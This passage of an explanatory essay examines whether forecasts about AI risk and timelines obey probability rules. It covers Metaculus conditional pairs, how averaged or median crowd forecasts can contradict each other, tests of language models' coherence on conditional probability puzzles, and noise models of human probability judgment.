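The same critic pressed the author to choose between the survey's conditional answers and the headline figure of 1.6%. Either the conditional answers were about right and the risk was much higher than 1.6%, or the headline figure was right and most respondents had given conditional probabilities that were far too high. The author chose the second option, arguing that the respondents had given single numbers when they were uncertain. On this view, one very low probability can make the result of the whole chain very low, but one very high probability can't make up for it, because no probability can exceed 100%.

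The critics have the better argument. If 60% is a respondent's best estimate, it already averages over the values she thinks possible, so her uncertainty is no reason to lower it. The simulations also randomly combine answers from different people. If people who give one step a high probability tend to give the others high probabilities too, this mixing separates their high answers and makes the average product too low.

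The author had a better case for looking at the spread of risks as well as the average. In the comments, the author compared the problem to buying a house in a neighborhood where one electrician did faulty wiring. The house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if that electrician wired it, and a 1% chance otherwise. The buyer's overall risk of a fire is still the average of the two, weighted by the chance that the bad electrician did the work. But she would want to find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to replace it.

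## Do the published numbers of crowds on AI questions add up?

The published numbers don't always add up. One pair of AI questions on Metaculus fails the range test by about ten percentage points. But failing the test is weaker evidence of incoherent reasoning in a crowd than in a person, because the averages or medians of coherent forecasters' answers can contradict each other.

### How a conditional pair works

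Metaculus builds each pair from two existing questions, a "parent" about the condition B and a "child" about the outcome A. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives an example in which the parent is whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would have at least 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child is whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave the child a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't, so a coherent unconditional forecast for the child must lie between those two numbers.

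When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch whose condition turned out false and does not score forecasts on it. It scores the other branch like an ordinary question once the child resolves. At first, both parent and child had to be yes-or-no questions. Metaculus later allowed children with numeric or date answers, but the parent must still be a yes-or-no question.

A pair uses the wording and deadlines of its parent and child questions, so mismatched definitions can't explain a contradiction. But the forecasters may be different people, because members can forecast on the pair without forecasting on the parent or the child. The pair's page shows the two conditional forecasts side by side, while P(A) and P(B) each have their own page, so a member can easily miss a contradiction.

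Some conditional pairs attract very few forecasters. Only 12 people forecast on Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, which asks when AI systems will be able to develop AI software, with and without American limits on computing capacity. Its parent question, *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023), had 80 forecasters in December 2024, when the community forecast was 0.1%. At that probability, a forecast on the "if yes" branch had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being scored. The US did not impose the limits, and Metaculus annulled that branch.

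For each question, Metaculus publishes the median of its members' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. This median can change even if nobody changes their mind. In Metaculus's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%.

### An AI pair that fails the range test

The table shows all four numbers for the early pair on US computing restrictions before 2050 and human-machine parity by 2040. The numbers come from different dates.

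| Forecast | Value | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity by 2040, P(B) | 96% | about 2,800 | November 2025 |
| Restrictions if parity | 30% | 52 | July 2025 |
| Restrictions if no parity | 15% | 52 | July 2025 |
| Restrictions, P(A) | 41.9% | 101 | December 2024 |
| Restrictions, P(A) | 39.9% | 106 | June 2026 |

The conditional forecasts come from Metaculus' *Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?*, and P(B) comes from Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016). The recomposed forecast is 0.96 × 0.30 + 0.04 × 0.15, or 29.4%. The unconditional forecast in June 2026 was 39.9%, which is 10.5 percentage points higher.

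The range test needs only the pair of conditional forecasts and the forecast for the child question. The forecast for the child question, *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022), was well above both conditional forecasts in December 2024 and June 2026. Unless it fell sharply in between, it was also above them in July 2025, so the forecasts fail the test.

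With parity at 96%, "restrictions" and "restrictions if parity" should have almost the same probability. If the "if no" forecast stays at 15%, the "if yes" forecast would have to be about 41% to match the unconditional forecast of 39.9%. A reader looking for the probability of restrictions in a world with human-level AI can therefore get either 30% or roughly 41% from the same website.

These numbers illustrate one contradiction. They can't show how common contradictions are, or whether any individual forecaster holds contradictory views.

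### How averages can contradict each other

Suppose two forecasters give these probabilities:

| | P(B) | P(A given B) | P(A given not-B) | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.46 |

Both forecasters are coherent. For Forecaster 1, 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, and for Forecaster 2, 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. But the crowd's averages fail the range test, because they put A at 30% whether or not B happens and at 46% overall.

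Each forecaster expects the branch in which they think A is more likely, so each has a high P(A). Averaging gives a conditional forecast of 0.5 from someone who thinks the condition is likely the same weight as a 0.1 from someone who thinks it isn't. The averages also suggest that B makes no difference to A, even though one forecaster thinks B raises the probability of A by 40 points and the other thinks B lowers it by the same amount.

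The size of the gap follows from a short calculation. For each forecaster, let b be P(B), let q be P(A|not-B), and let d be the conditional difference, P(A|B) minus P(A|not-B). The law of total probability then becomes:

P(A) = q + b × d

Averaging both sides across the crowd gives:

average P(A) = average q + average of (b × d)

Someone who has only the published averages will instead compute:

recomposed forecast = average q + (average b) × (average d)

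Subtracting the second from the first leaves:

gap = average of (b × d) − (average b) × (average d)

The right-hand side is the covariance of b and d, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the example, b × d is 0.36 for Forecaster 1 and −0.04 for Forecaster 2, so the average is 0.16. The average d is zero, so the gap is also 0.16, the difference between 46% and 30%.

The gap is positive if people who think B is more likely also tend to think B raises the probability of A more. It is zero if everyone agrees on either P(B) or the conditional difference. For given values of b and d, disagreement about q doesn't affect the gap, because the average of q appears in both formulas and cancels out.

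For a crowd of coherent forecasters, the gap between averages can't exceed 50 percentage points in either direction. If all of them agree that B doesn't make A less likely, the limit is 25 points. Realistic gaps may be much smaller, as with the forecasts about a war between major powers in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. If each camp were one person with its median forecasts, the concerned person would give the war an 11.5% chance and have a conditional difference of about 17 points, against 2% and 0.1 points for the skeptic. The covariance would be 0.004, so averaging would create a gap of only 0.4 percentage points. The camps disagree enormously about the risk, but the gap is small because both think the war is unlikely, which keeps their probabilities for it close together.

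This problem doesn't arise with the probabilities of plain events. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe the coherent forecasts for a list of events as a convex polytope, a shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The average of two coherent sets of forecasts lies on the line between them, so it is also coherent. In one of their examples, the probability of rain must equal the probability of warm rain plus the probability of cold rain. If every forecaster's numbers satisfy this rule, so do the averages.

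A conditional forecast is a ratio, P(A and B) divided by P(B), and the average of several ratios usually differs from the ratio of the averages. The two forecasters above give "A and B" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.01, which average 0.23. Dividing this by the average P(B) of 0.5 gives 0.46. The same method gives 0.46 for the other branch, so the contradiction disappears. This method weights each person's conditional forecast by how likely they think the condition is.

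### Medians are worse

Metaculus publishes medians, and the covariance formula doesn't apply to them. Medians can contradict each other even when everyone agrees on P(B). Suppose three coherent forecasters all put B at 50%:

| | P(A given B) | P(A given not-B) | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
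| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The averages fit together, as the formula implies, but the medians give A a 10% chance on either branch and a 50% chance overall. Each branch has one high forecast, which doesn't affect the median because it is an outlier. In the last column, the two forecasters who made those high forecasts are a majority, because each one's high conditional forecast raises their P(A).

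Metaculus warns in its help pages that the medians in a group of questions are "not constrained to sum to 100%", even if only one of the outcomes can happen.

The use of medians is unlikely to explain the contradiction about computing restrictions, however. Suppose the 52 people who answered the pair had also answered the child question, and each thought parity was at least 90% likely. The highest coherent P(A) for any of them would be 0.9 × P(A|B) + 0.1, which requires certainty that restrictions would come if parity did not. Their median P(A|B) is 30%, so their median P(A) could be at most 37%, below the published 39.9%. A realistic figure would be much lower, because their median forecast for restrictions without parity was 15%.

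That leaves three possibilities. Some of the 52 may have thought parity was much less likely, perhaps because they answered years ago. Some may have contradicted themselves. Or the 100 or so people behind the unconditional forecast may have had different opinions from the 52 behind the pair.

Chance differences between the two groups could account for a large part of the 10 to 12 point gap between P(A) and the "if yes" forecast. In December 2024, Metaculus showed a range of 22.1% to 60% next to the unconditional median. If the middle half of the forecasts fell in that range and forecasts on the pair were about as spread out, the medians of two separate groups of 52 and 101 people drawn from the same population would typically differ by about 6 points (one standard error, assuming a normal distribution). Giving recent forecasts more weight makes chance differences larger, because each median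 then depends on fewer people. Chance differences would be smaller if many people answered both questions.

### The AI timeline questions

The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* makes the best-known complaint about contradictory AI forecasts on Metaculus. It compares three questions. One asks when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI, which must do well on a mathematics exam and learn a classic Atari game, among other tests. Another asks the same about the first general AI, which must also assemble a model car and pass a two-hour conversation test with judges trying to expose it. The community forecasts were April 2026 and January 2031, about 57 months apart. But the third question asks how many months will separate weakly general AI from superintelligent AI, and the community forecast was only 25.82.

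The post confirms that the third question used the same definition for the stronger system, but leaves open whether it did for the weaker one. If the third question requires a more capable "weak" AGI than the first does, it measures the wait from a later date, and a shorter wait would be coherent.

Commenters suggested several other explanations:

- The people answering the questions may be different and may not know about the other questions.
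- Forecasters forget to update old forecasts.
- The median of a difference doesn't have to equal the difference between two medians.

The third explanation could be enough on its own. Suppose a single forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely:

| | Weak AGI | General AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | 2026 | 2036 | 10 years |
| Future 2 | 2027 | 2029 | 2 years |
| Future 3 | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years |
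| Median | 2027 | 2032 | 2 years |

Her median dates are five years apart, but her median wait is two years. Those figures are close to the 57 and 26 months on Metaculus. She hasn't contradicted herself, because the gap between two median dates need not equal the median wait. The gap between her mean dates does equal her mean wait, and both are 4⅔ years.

The Metaculus forecasts have the long tail that makes medians and means diverge. In July 2025, the Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) had a median of 29.9 months, but the crowd put a 12.1% probability on a wait of more than 600 months. Those long waits contribute at least 72 months to the mean, so the mean is more than twice the median. Comparing the published medians therefore can't show that the forecasts contradict each other.

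The mismatch may also be partly due to different crowds answering the two questions. In October 2025, Metaculus listed about 1,800 forecasters for the question about when the first general AI would arrive and 332 for the question about the wait. The median forecast for the wait had risen to 32.8 months by then.

The discrepancy was larger in the past. In the discussion of *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?*, one person noticed an 11-year difference between the dates for weak and general AI, with superintelligence expected about ten months after the first AGI. A commenter replied that others had pointed out this inconsistency at least twice, but it remained. Medians could in principle produce even that discrepancy, but its size makes it more likely that different definitions, different crowds or old forecasts are part of the explanation.

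One commenter on the timelines post suggested that the crowd was too small and too poorly motivated to remove an arbitrage opportunity, a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices. But Metaculus combines members' probability estimates and has no trading, so someone who spots a contradiction can't profit by trading against it. She can only add or change her own forecasts, which barely moves the median of a large crowd.

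### When a group's figures don't match its members' answers

Surveys have the same problem, even when researchers check each person's answers. McCaslin and colleagues published a diagram of how three events would change experts' estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction. They warn in their tenth footnote that the probabilities in the diagram don't reproduce the scores they report for how informative each event is.

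The scores measure how much a person expects to update on learning whether an event happened. McCaslin and colleagues calculated a score for each person and then averaged the scores. They built the diagram differently because the experts had answered different sets of questions. They multiplied the whole group's average estimate of extinction risk, 17%, by the average factor by which experts would raise or lower their estimates. In the footnote, they write that these average updates "sometimes tell a quite different story" from the individual scores.

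An invented example shows how the method behind the diagram can mislead. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 2% and would multiply it by five if the event happened, giving 10%. Another puts it at 32% and wouldn't change it. Their average risk is 17% and their average factor is three, and multiplying these gives a conditional risk of 51%. But their actual conditional forecasts, 10% and 32%, average only 21%. The method gives a higher figure because the first expert's large factor raises the average factor, which is then applied to an average risk that comes mostly from the second expert.

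The opposite can also happen. In the earlier example with two forecasters, each would learn a lot from finding out whether B happened. But a score calculated from their average conditional forecasts would be zero, because the two averages are identical. A researcher who used the group's averages to choose which AI developments to monitor would drop B, even though both forecasters think it matters.

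McCaslin and colleagues' footnote shows why the individual answers matter, since nobody can recover them from the averages in a diagram. It isn't evidence that any expert was incoherent.

### The missing audit

Nobody appears to have published a systematic audit of conditional pairs on Metaculus, linked conditional markets on Manifold (a play-money trading site), or similar questions elsewhere, so the frequency of contradictions in crowd forecasts about AI is unknown. It can't be estimated from the cases people have noticed, because contradictions attract more attention than forecasts that add up.

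The *Conditional Cup*, a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to December 2024, would be a good place to start. It introduced one conditional question a week, with about 60 planned, and asked forecasters to predict both branches. The tournament wasn't specifically about AI, so it would give a rate of incoherence for conditional pairs in general.

An audit would need all four forecasts from the same moment, which isn't possible with the published numbers for the computing pair. It could then apply the range test and calculate the gap for each pair, first using everyone's forecasts and then using only those of members who had recently answered all four questions. If the gap shrank the second time, part of it would be due to different crowds or old forecasts.

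To find out how much of the remaining gap comes from individual incoherence, the auditor could replace the medians with simple averages. For the members who answered every question, the gap between the averages equals the covariance plus the average of their individual gaps, and the auditor could calculate both from their answers. But positive and negative individual gaps cancel out in an average, so the auditor would also need to check how many members contradicted themselves and by how much.

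## Do language models used as forecasters do better?

On constructed puzzles, the best language models of 2026 obey the law of total probability to within about two percentage points on average. Nobody appears to have published the same test on forecasts about AI, and earlier models often failed on real forecasting questions.

People now use these models in place of human forecasters, and at least three companies (FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen) offer conditional forecasts from AI systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that specialized AI systems equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes part of the evidence, objecting that ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares models that keep improving with human forecasts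 from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, so it has a stake in the answer.

A language model usually gets each question in a separate call, so it can't look back at its earlier answers as a person answering four linked questions in a row can. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives an invented example in which a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely, because anyone who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%. The paper calls this kind of incoherence "the rule rather than the exception" for language models.

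FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a product guide, describes a system that forecasts P(A|B) and P(A|not-B) together so that they "stay coherent with each other". However, any two values of these probabilities are coherent, because the law of total probability constrains them only once P(A) is known. Forecasting them together can make the reasoning behind them consistent, but the output includes neither P(A) nor P(B), so a customer who wants to apply the range test has to request the unconditional forecast separately.

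### Seven models and a textile plant

Potash tested the law of total probability directly. Each of his puzzles gives a model a short set of records and asks about an event X that depends on a hidden fact z. In one puzzle, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the records show how each source did in the past. X is the plant closing, and z is whether one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The correct answers are:

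- P(Gazette is careful) = 0.258
- P(plant closes | careful) = 0.114
- P(plant closes | careless) = 0.374
- P(plant closes) = 0.307

These probabilities are consistent, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash also asked for the probability that the Gazette is careless, so this puzzle took five separate calls. He uses "residual" for the gap, in log-odds, between a model's direct answer and its recomposed forecast. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, and the table shows each model's average absolute residual over 90 puzzles.

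| Model | Mean residual (log-odds) | Mean gap (percentage points) | Persistent residual (log-odds) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
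| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The difference between the top two models could be due to chance, but both were clearly more coherent than the bottom three. The typical gap was smaller than the mean. GPT-6.1 Sol's median gap was only 0.3 percentage points, so a few large gaps account for much of its mean.

Mean residuals were much larger on the hardest puzzles. On the simpler puzzles that stated every probability, no model's mean residual was above 0.055. The hardest puzzles described the evidence in words such as "almost always", and X was true only if several linked claims were all true. On these, the mean residual was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Forecasts about AI are probably more like the hardest puzzles, because nobody supplies the probabilities and the outcome often depends on several uncertain developments.

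### Separating noise from contradiction

A model can fail this test without holding contradictory views if its answers vary from call to call. To distinguish contradiction from this variation, Potash asked 60 of the puzzles in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If a puzzle's residual is about +0.3 in all three wordings, the model's judgments conflict, but if it is +0.3 in one and −0.3 in another, the model is unstable.

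Averaging the three residuals removes some of the noise, but a third of its variance remains. Potash therefore subtracts that third:

(persistent residual)² = average of (mean residual over three wordings)² − (noise variance) / 3

The persistent residual squares the misses before averaging, so it gives large misses more weight than the mean residual does. DeepSeek's persistent residual is higher than its mean residual because the model was almost exact on most puzzles and consistently wrong on a few.

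GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers should remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's errors persisted across wordings, so asking again wouldn't help. The persistent residual was statistically distinguishable from zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, though GPT's was small. Opus's estimate was zero, but the data are compatible with a value as high as 0.14.

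A fixed correction wouldn't help either. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its recomposed forecasts and Gemini's tended to be lower, but most of both models' persistent error varied from puzzle to puzzle.

### Large gaps and wrong answers

Potash found that incoherent answers were also less accurate for all seven models, which could be checked because every puzzle had a correct answer. The rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error in the direct answer ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, where 1 would mean that the puzzles fall in the same order on both measures. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1.

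This relationship is partly arithmetic, because direct and recomposed answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The residual is still a useful warning, since a user can calculate it before anyone knows the outcome.

When the direct and recomposed forecasts differed, the more accurate one depended on the model. The recomposed forecast was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's 25 most incoherent cases, but in only 28% of Haiku's 32. DeepSeek's recomposed forecasts went wrong mainly because it misjudged the probability of the condition, while its conditional forecasts were more accurate. Over all cases, the recomposed forecast beat the direct one between 39% and 49% of the time, depending on the model.

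Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer). That comparison is weak because the models differ in many other ways. But Potash also compared the three wordings of the same puzzle and found no sign that wording which prompted more reasoning made the results more or less coherent.

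Reasoning may still help. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally broke Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Models that could reason before answering and run code did much better. Potash compared longer with shorter reasoning, which is a different question from whether it helps to reason at all or to use code for the arithmetic.

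In five further puzzles, Potash asked about interventions. In one, he asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 67%, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, but most of those came from the better production line. Combining DeepSeek's own answers about the two lines gives the correct figure, 60.5%. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging on the same puzzle. Apart from these two errors, the models' answers about interventions almost exactly matched the values computed from their other answers.

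Potash chose puzzles in which the correct probabilities of X and z were between 10% and 90%, and in which the hidden fact changed the probability of X by at least 10 points. By contrast, many forecasts of AI catastrophe are well below 10%, and many conditions that people ask about may barely change the probability of the outcome. A similar test on AI questions would be cheap, since the whole run with GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $4.

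### Earlier models on real forecasting questions

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, tested an earlier generation of models on questions closer to actual forecasting. The researchers took some questions from Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. They built groups of logically related questions and asked the models each question separately.

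Three of their ten checks involve conditional forecasts. One tests whether P(B) × P(A|B) equals the probability that both A and B happen, and another extends this to a chain of three events. The third, which they call the expected-evidence check, applies the law of total probability. In one example, the forecaster gives the probability that the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, the probability that the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in 2026, and the probability of that revenue if they do and if they don't.

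Paleka and colleagues measured incoherence by the profit it would give a trader. They treated the model's forecasts as the opening prices of an automated market. A trader moves the prices to a coherent set and, on each question, earns the logarithm of the new price of the outcome that occurs minus the logarithm of its old price. Conditional questions pay nothing if the condition isn't met. The measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee, and a group of forecasts fails the test if that profit is at least 0.01. A profit of 0.01 is roughly what a trader could guarantee if the model gave 50% and 60% to two outcomes when exactly one must happen.

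The table shows how often two models failed on the questions from news articles.

| Check | o1-mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, reworded | 53% | 27% |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52% | 43% |
| P(B) × P(A given B) = P(A and B) | 66% | 88% |
| Chain of three events | 54% | 85% |
| Law of total probability | 45% | 27% |

On the questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini, a reasoning model, broke the law of total probability 47% of the time. It did no better on the simpler checks, and it gave inconsistent answers to reworded questions more than half the time. Some of its failures on the conditional checks may therefore be noise, but the study didn't separate noise from persistent incoherence, which Potash later did.

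A model can easily satisfy the law of total probability without making good use of the condition if its forecasts for P(A), P(A|B) and P(A|not-B) are all about the same. A model that answered 50% to everything would pass this check perfectly but fail the product check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. GPT-4o mini failed the product check more than three times as often as the law of total probability check, as one would expect if it adjusted its forecasts too little for the condition. The failure rates alone can't confirm this explanation.

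The two checks also differ in how closely they track accuracy. Across the models, the correlation between violations of the product check and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the law of total probability, it was 0.20 and −0.11. With a second measure of incoherence, based on statistical noise, the figures for the law of total probability were 0.77 and 0.06. A model's score on the total probability check is therefore an unreliable guide to its overall accuracy. The sample was also small, about a dozen combinations of model and prompt, and better models may be both more coherent and more accurate for other reasons.

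The second measure treats each forecast as if it came from 400 simulated futures, and flags a gap larger than 2.58 standard deviations. In the licensing law example, the forecaster's recomposed forecast was 17%. If her direct forecast is 25%, the gap is about 3.0 standard deviations and she fails. If it is 12%, the gap is about 2.3 and she passes, even though a bettor could still guarantee a profit against her.

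For rare outcomes, this tolerance can hide large relative differences. Suppose a model gives a condition a 50% chance of being met, and gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance either way but a 2% chance overall. The overall forecast is double the 1% implied by the conditional forecasts, yet the gap is only about 1.3 standard deviations, well within the tolerance. On Potash's scale the residual would be 0.70, nearly twice Haiku's average. Researchers who audit forecasts of AI risk would therefore get very different results depending on which measure they chose.

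### Are the conditional forecasts themselves any good?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions in about late 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Alexander, who spoke to people at the institute. He says the models apparently had "some kind of weird misunderstanding" of what a conditional forecast is. The institute doesn't appear to have published its own account, so the models, the number of questions and the size of the difference are unknown.

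A model can be inaccurate on conditional questions and still be coherent. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of A if B happens, a 10% chance if it doesn't, and an even chance of B. The correct P(A) is then 20%. A model that ignores the condition and answers 20% to all three questions about A is coherent, but its conditional forecasts are wrong and it misses the effect of B. If it instead answers 40% if B happens and 20% if it doesn't, those forecasts and an even chance of B imply a P(A) of 30%, so the model is incoherent if it still gives P(A) as 20%. The institute's finding, as Alexander relays it, fits either pattern.

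The experts he spoke to expected models to improve gradually at conditional forecasting rather than suddenly master it. They thought current models were still worse at it than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how the models compared with an average smart person. The institute expected results from a new benchmark within a few months.

Measuring progress on real events is slow because only the branch that happens can be scored. To get around this, the institute is also using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, so they can compare the model's forecasts with what happens in both branches. How well a model forecasts a game may not show how well it forecasts AI, but comparing its conditional and ordinary forecasts could still be informative.

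### The context around each question

Forecasting systems often give a model news and other background before asking for a probability, which can make its answers less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about stock returns, with each question in a separate session. In further tests on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, adding the company's name and a recent headline increased incoherence. Changing irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. None of the questions in the main test was conditional, but the finding matters for conditional forecasts because a system may look up different background for P(A) than for P(A|B).

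The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. By this measure, making a typical set of Mistral's forecasts coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

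When a problem is split among several models, their forecasts can be incoherent together even if each model is coherent on its own. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four models that each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest stock market launch by an American AI startup in 2026. The sectors were infrastructure, model developers, applications and everything else, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 250% because no model was told that its question was part of a set.

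Kotawala also tested four models on 1,876 groups of linked questions. Between 33% and 94% of the combined answers were incoherent, counting even tiny violations. The groups involved opposites, combinations and lists of exclusive outcomes, but not conditional forecasts.

If every model answers every question coherently, averaging their answers solves the problem for questions like these. It doesn't reliably solve it for conditional forecasts, for the same reason that averaging people's forecasts doesn't.

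## Why do a single forecaster's numbers fail to add up?

Single forecasters contradict themselves, though averaging different people's forecasts can also create a contradiction that no individual holds. Psychologists mainly attribute these self-contradictions to random noise in each answer and to question wording that changes which possibilities come to mind. A forecaster may also misread a conditional question. Researchers tested these ideas on weather, colored shapes and general future events, so applying them to AI forecasts is an inference.

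### Random noise

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors when they consult their memories. In their model, someone who wants the probability of rain recalls past days and counts the rainy ones. She misreads each day with chance d, taking a dry day for a rainy one or the reverse. If the true share of rainy days is P, she correctly counts (1 − d)P of all the days as rainy and wrongly adds d(1 − P). Her average answer is:

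(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

This pulls her answers towards 50% and makes her answers for the parts of an event add up to more than her answer for the whole. Her average answers for "A and B" and "A and not-B" total (1 − 2d)P(A) + 2d, because each includes a d term. Her average answer for A alone is (1 − 2d)P(A) + d, so the total exceeds it by d, whatever A and B are.

Costello and Watts asked students to rate the chances of Irish weather events from 0 to 100 and analyzed 66 students' answers. When an event was split in two, the answers for the parts added up to about 26 points more than the answer for the whole. Splitting "A or B" into three parts should double the excess, and the measured excess was 49 points. In other combinations, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), the noise term d cancels, so the average should be zero. It was −3.9 points in this experiment and 0.7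 in an earlier one. Yet in the earlier experiment, 49% of the answers for "A and B" were higher than the same person's answer for A or for B. If people used rules of thumb unrelated to probability theory, averages this close to zero would have to be luck.

Nilsson and colleagues asked people the same questions twice and averaged the answers. Averaging should remove some of the noise, but the averages put "A and B" above one of its parts more often than the single answers did, which seems to count against noise as the cause. Costello and Watts attribute the increase to rounding. Participants answered in steps of ten points, so A and "A and B" often got the same number, and averaging breaks such ties. In a simulation with noise and rounding, the error rate rose from 16% for single answers to 19% for averages. Noise could therefore have produced Nilsson's result, though the simulation can't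 show that it did.

### Noise in conditional forecasts

The 2012 model covered only unconditional probabilities. Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, extended it to P(A|B), which a person estimates by recalling cases of B and counting those that are also A. She can now misread B as well as A, so some cases without B slip into the count. Her average answer becomes:

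P(A|B) answer = [(1 − 2d)² P(A and B) + d(1 − 2d)(P(A) + P(B)) + d²] / [(1 − 2d)P(B) + d]

The table applies both formulas to the licensing law, with d = 0.05. The forecaster's judgments would be coherent if she made no errors.

| Question | Without noise | Average answer with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Law passes, P(B) | 30% | 32.0% |
| Accident if law | 10% | 15.0% |
| Accident if no law | 20% | 22.8% |
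| Accident, P(A) | 17% | 20.3% |
| Law and accident | 3% | 7.7% |
| No law and accident | 14% | 17.6% |

Noise raises every number and shrinks the conditional difference from −10 points to −7.8. But the average gap between P(A) and the weighted average of the conditional forecasts is zero, because 0.320 × 0.150 + 0.680 × 0.228 = 0.203. Only the "and" forecasts don't add up to P(A), since they total 25.3%, which is d (5 points) too high.

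The data from 60 students matched this prediction. The average gap was 2 percentage points in one group and −2 in the other, though individual gaps were often large, with a standard deviation of 20 points. But P(A and B) exceeded P(B) × P(A|B) by 14 points in one group and 10 in the other. If noise is the main cause of incoherence, a forecaster's P(A) should therefore be above her recomposed forecast about as often as below it.

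An average gap of zero doesn't prove that noise is the cause, because one student's stable error could have canceled another's. Each student answered each question only once, so the data can't distinguish noise from stable error. Researchers would have to ask the same person the same questions again, much as Potash did with language models.

Noise also makes the range test easy to fail when the condition hardly matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks B is irrelevant to A, and her answers for P(A), P(A|B) and P(A|not-B) vary independently around the same value. Each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one, so P(A) falls outside the range of the other two in two thirds of cases. Rounding prevents some of these failures, because ties pass the test. A forecaster who can see her earlier answers can also avoid failing by repeating them.

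### Very small probabilities

If a forecaster really believes the risk of extinction is 0.1%, a d of 0.05 makes her average answer 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05, or 5.09%, which is about 51 times what she believes. If she instead gives separate forecasts for "extinction with a licensing law" and "extinction without one", the two add up to about 10.1% on average, and as with the 5.09%, nearly all of that is noise.

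This version of the model can't describe the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, whose median forecast was 0.1%. Its average answers never fall below d, so the skeptics' d would have to be 0.1% or less, compared with about 25% for the students in the 2012 study. People also have no memories of human extinctions to count. The students answered in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so they couldn't have given a forecast of 0.1%.

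Noise may instead multiply tiny forecasts by some factor, like Participant 21's two tenfold revisions. This is conjecture, because the weather experiments did not test it.

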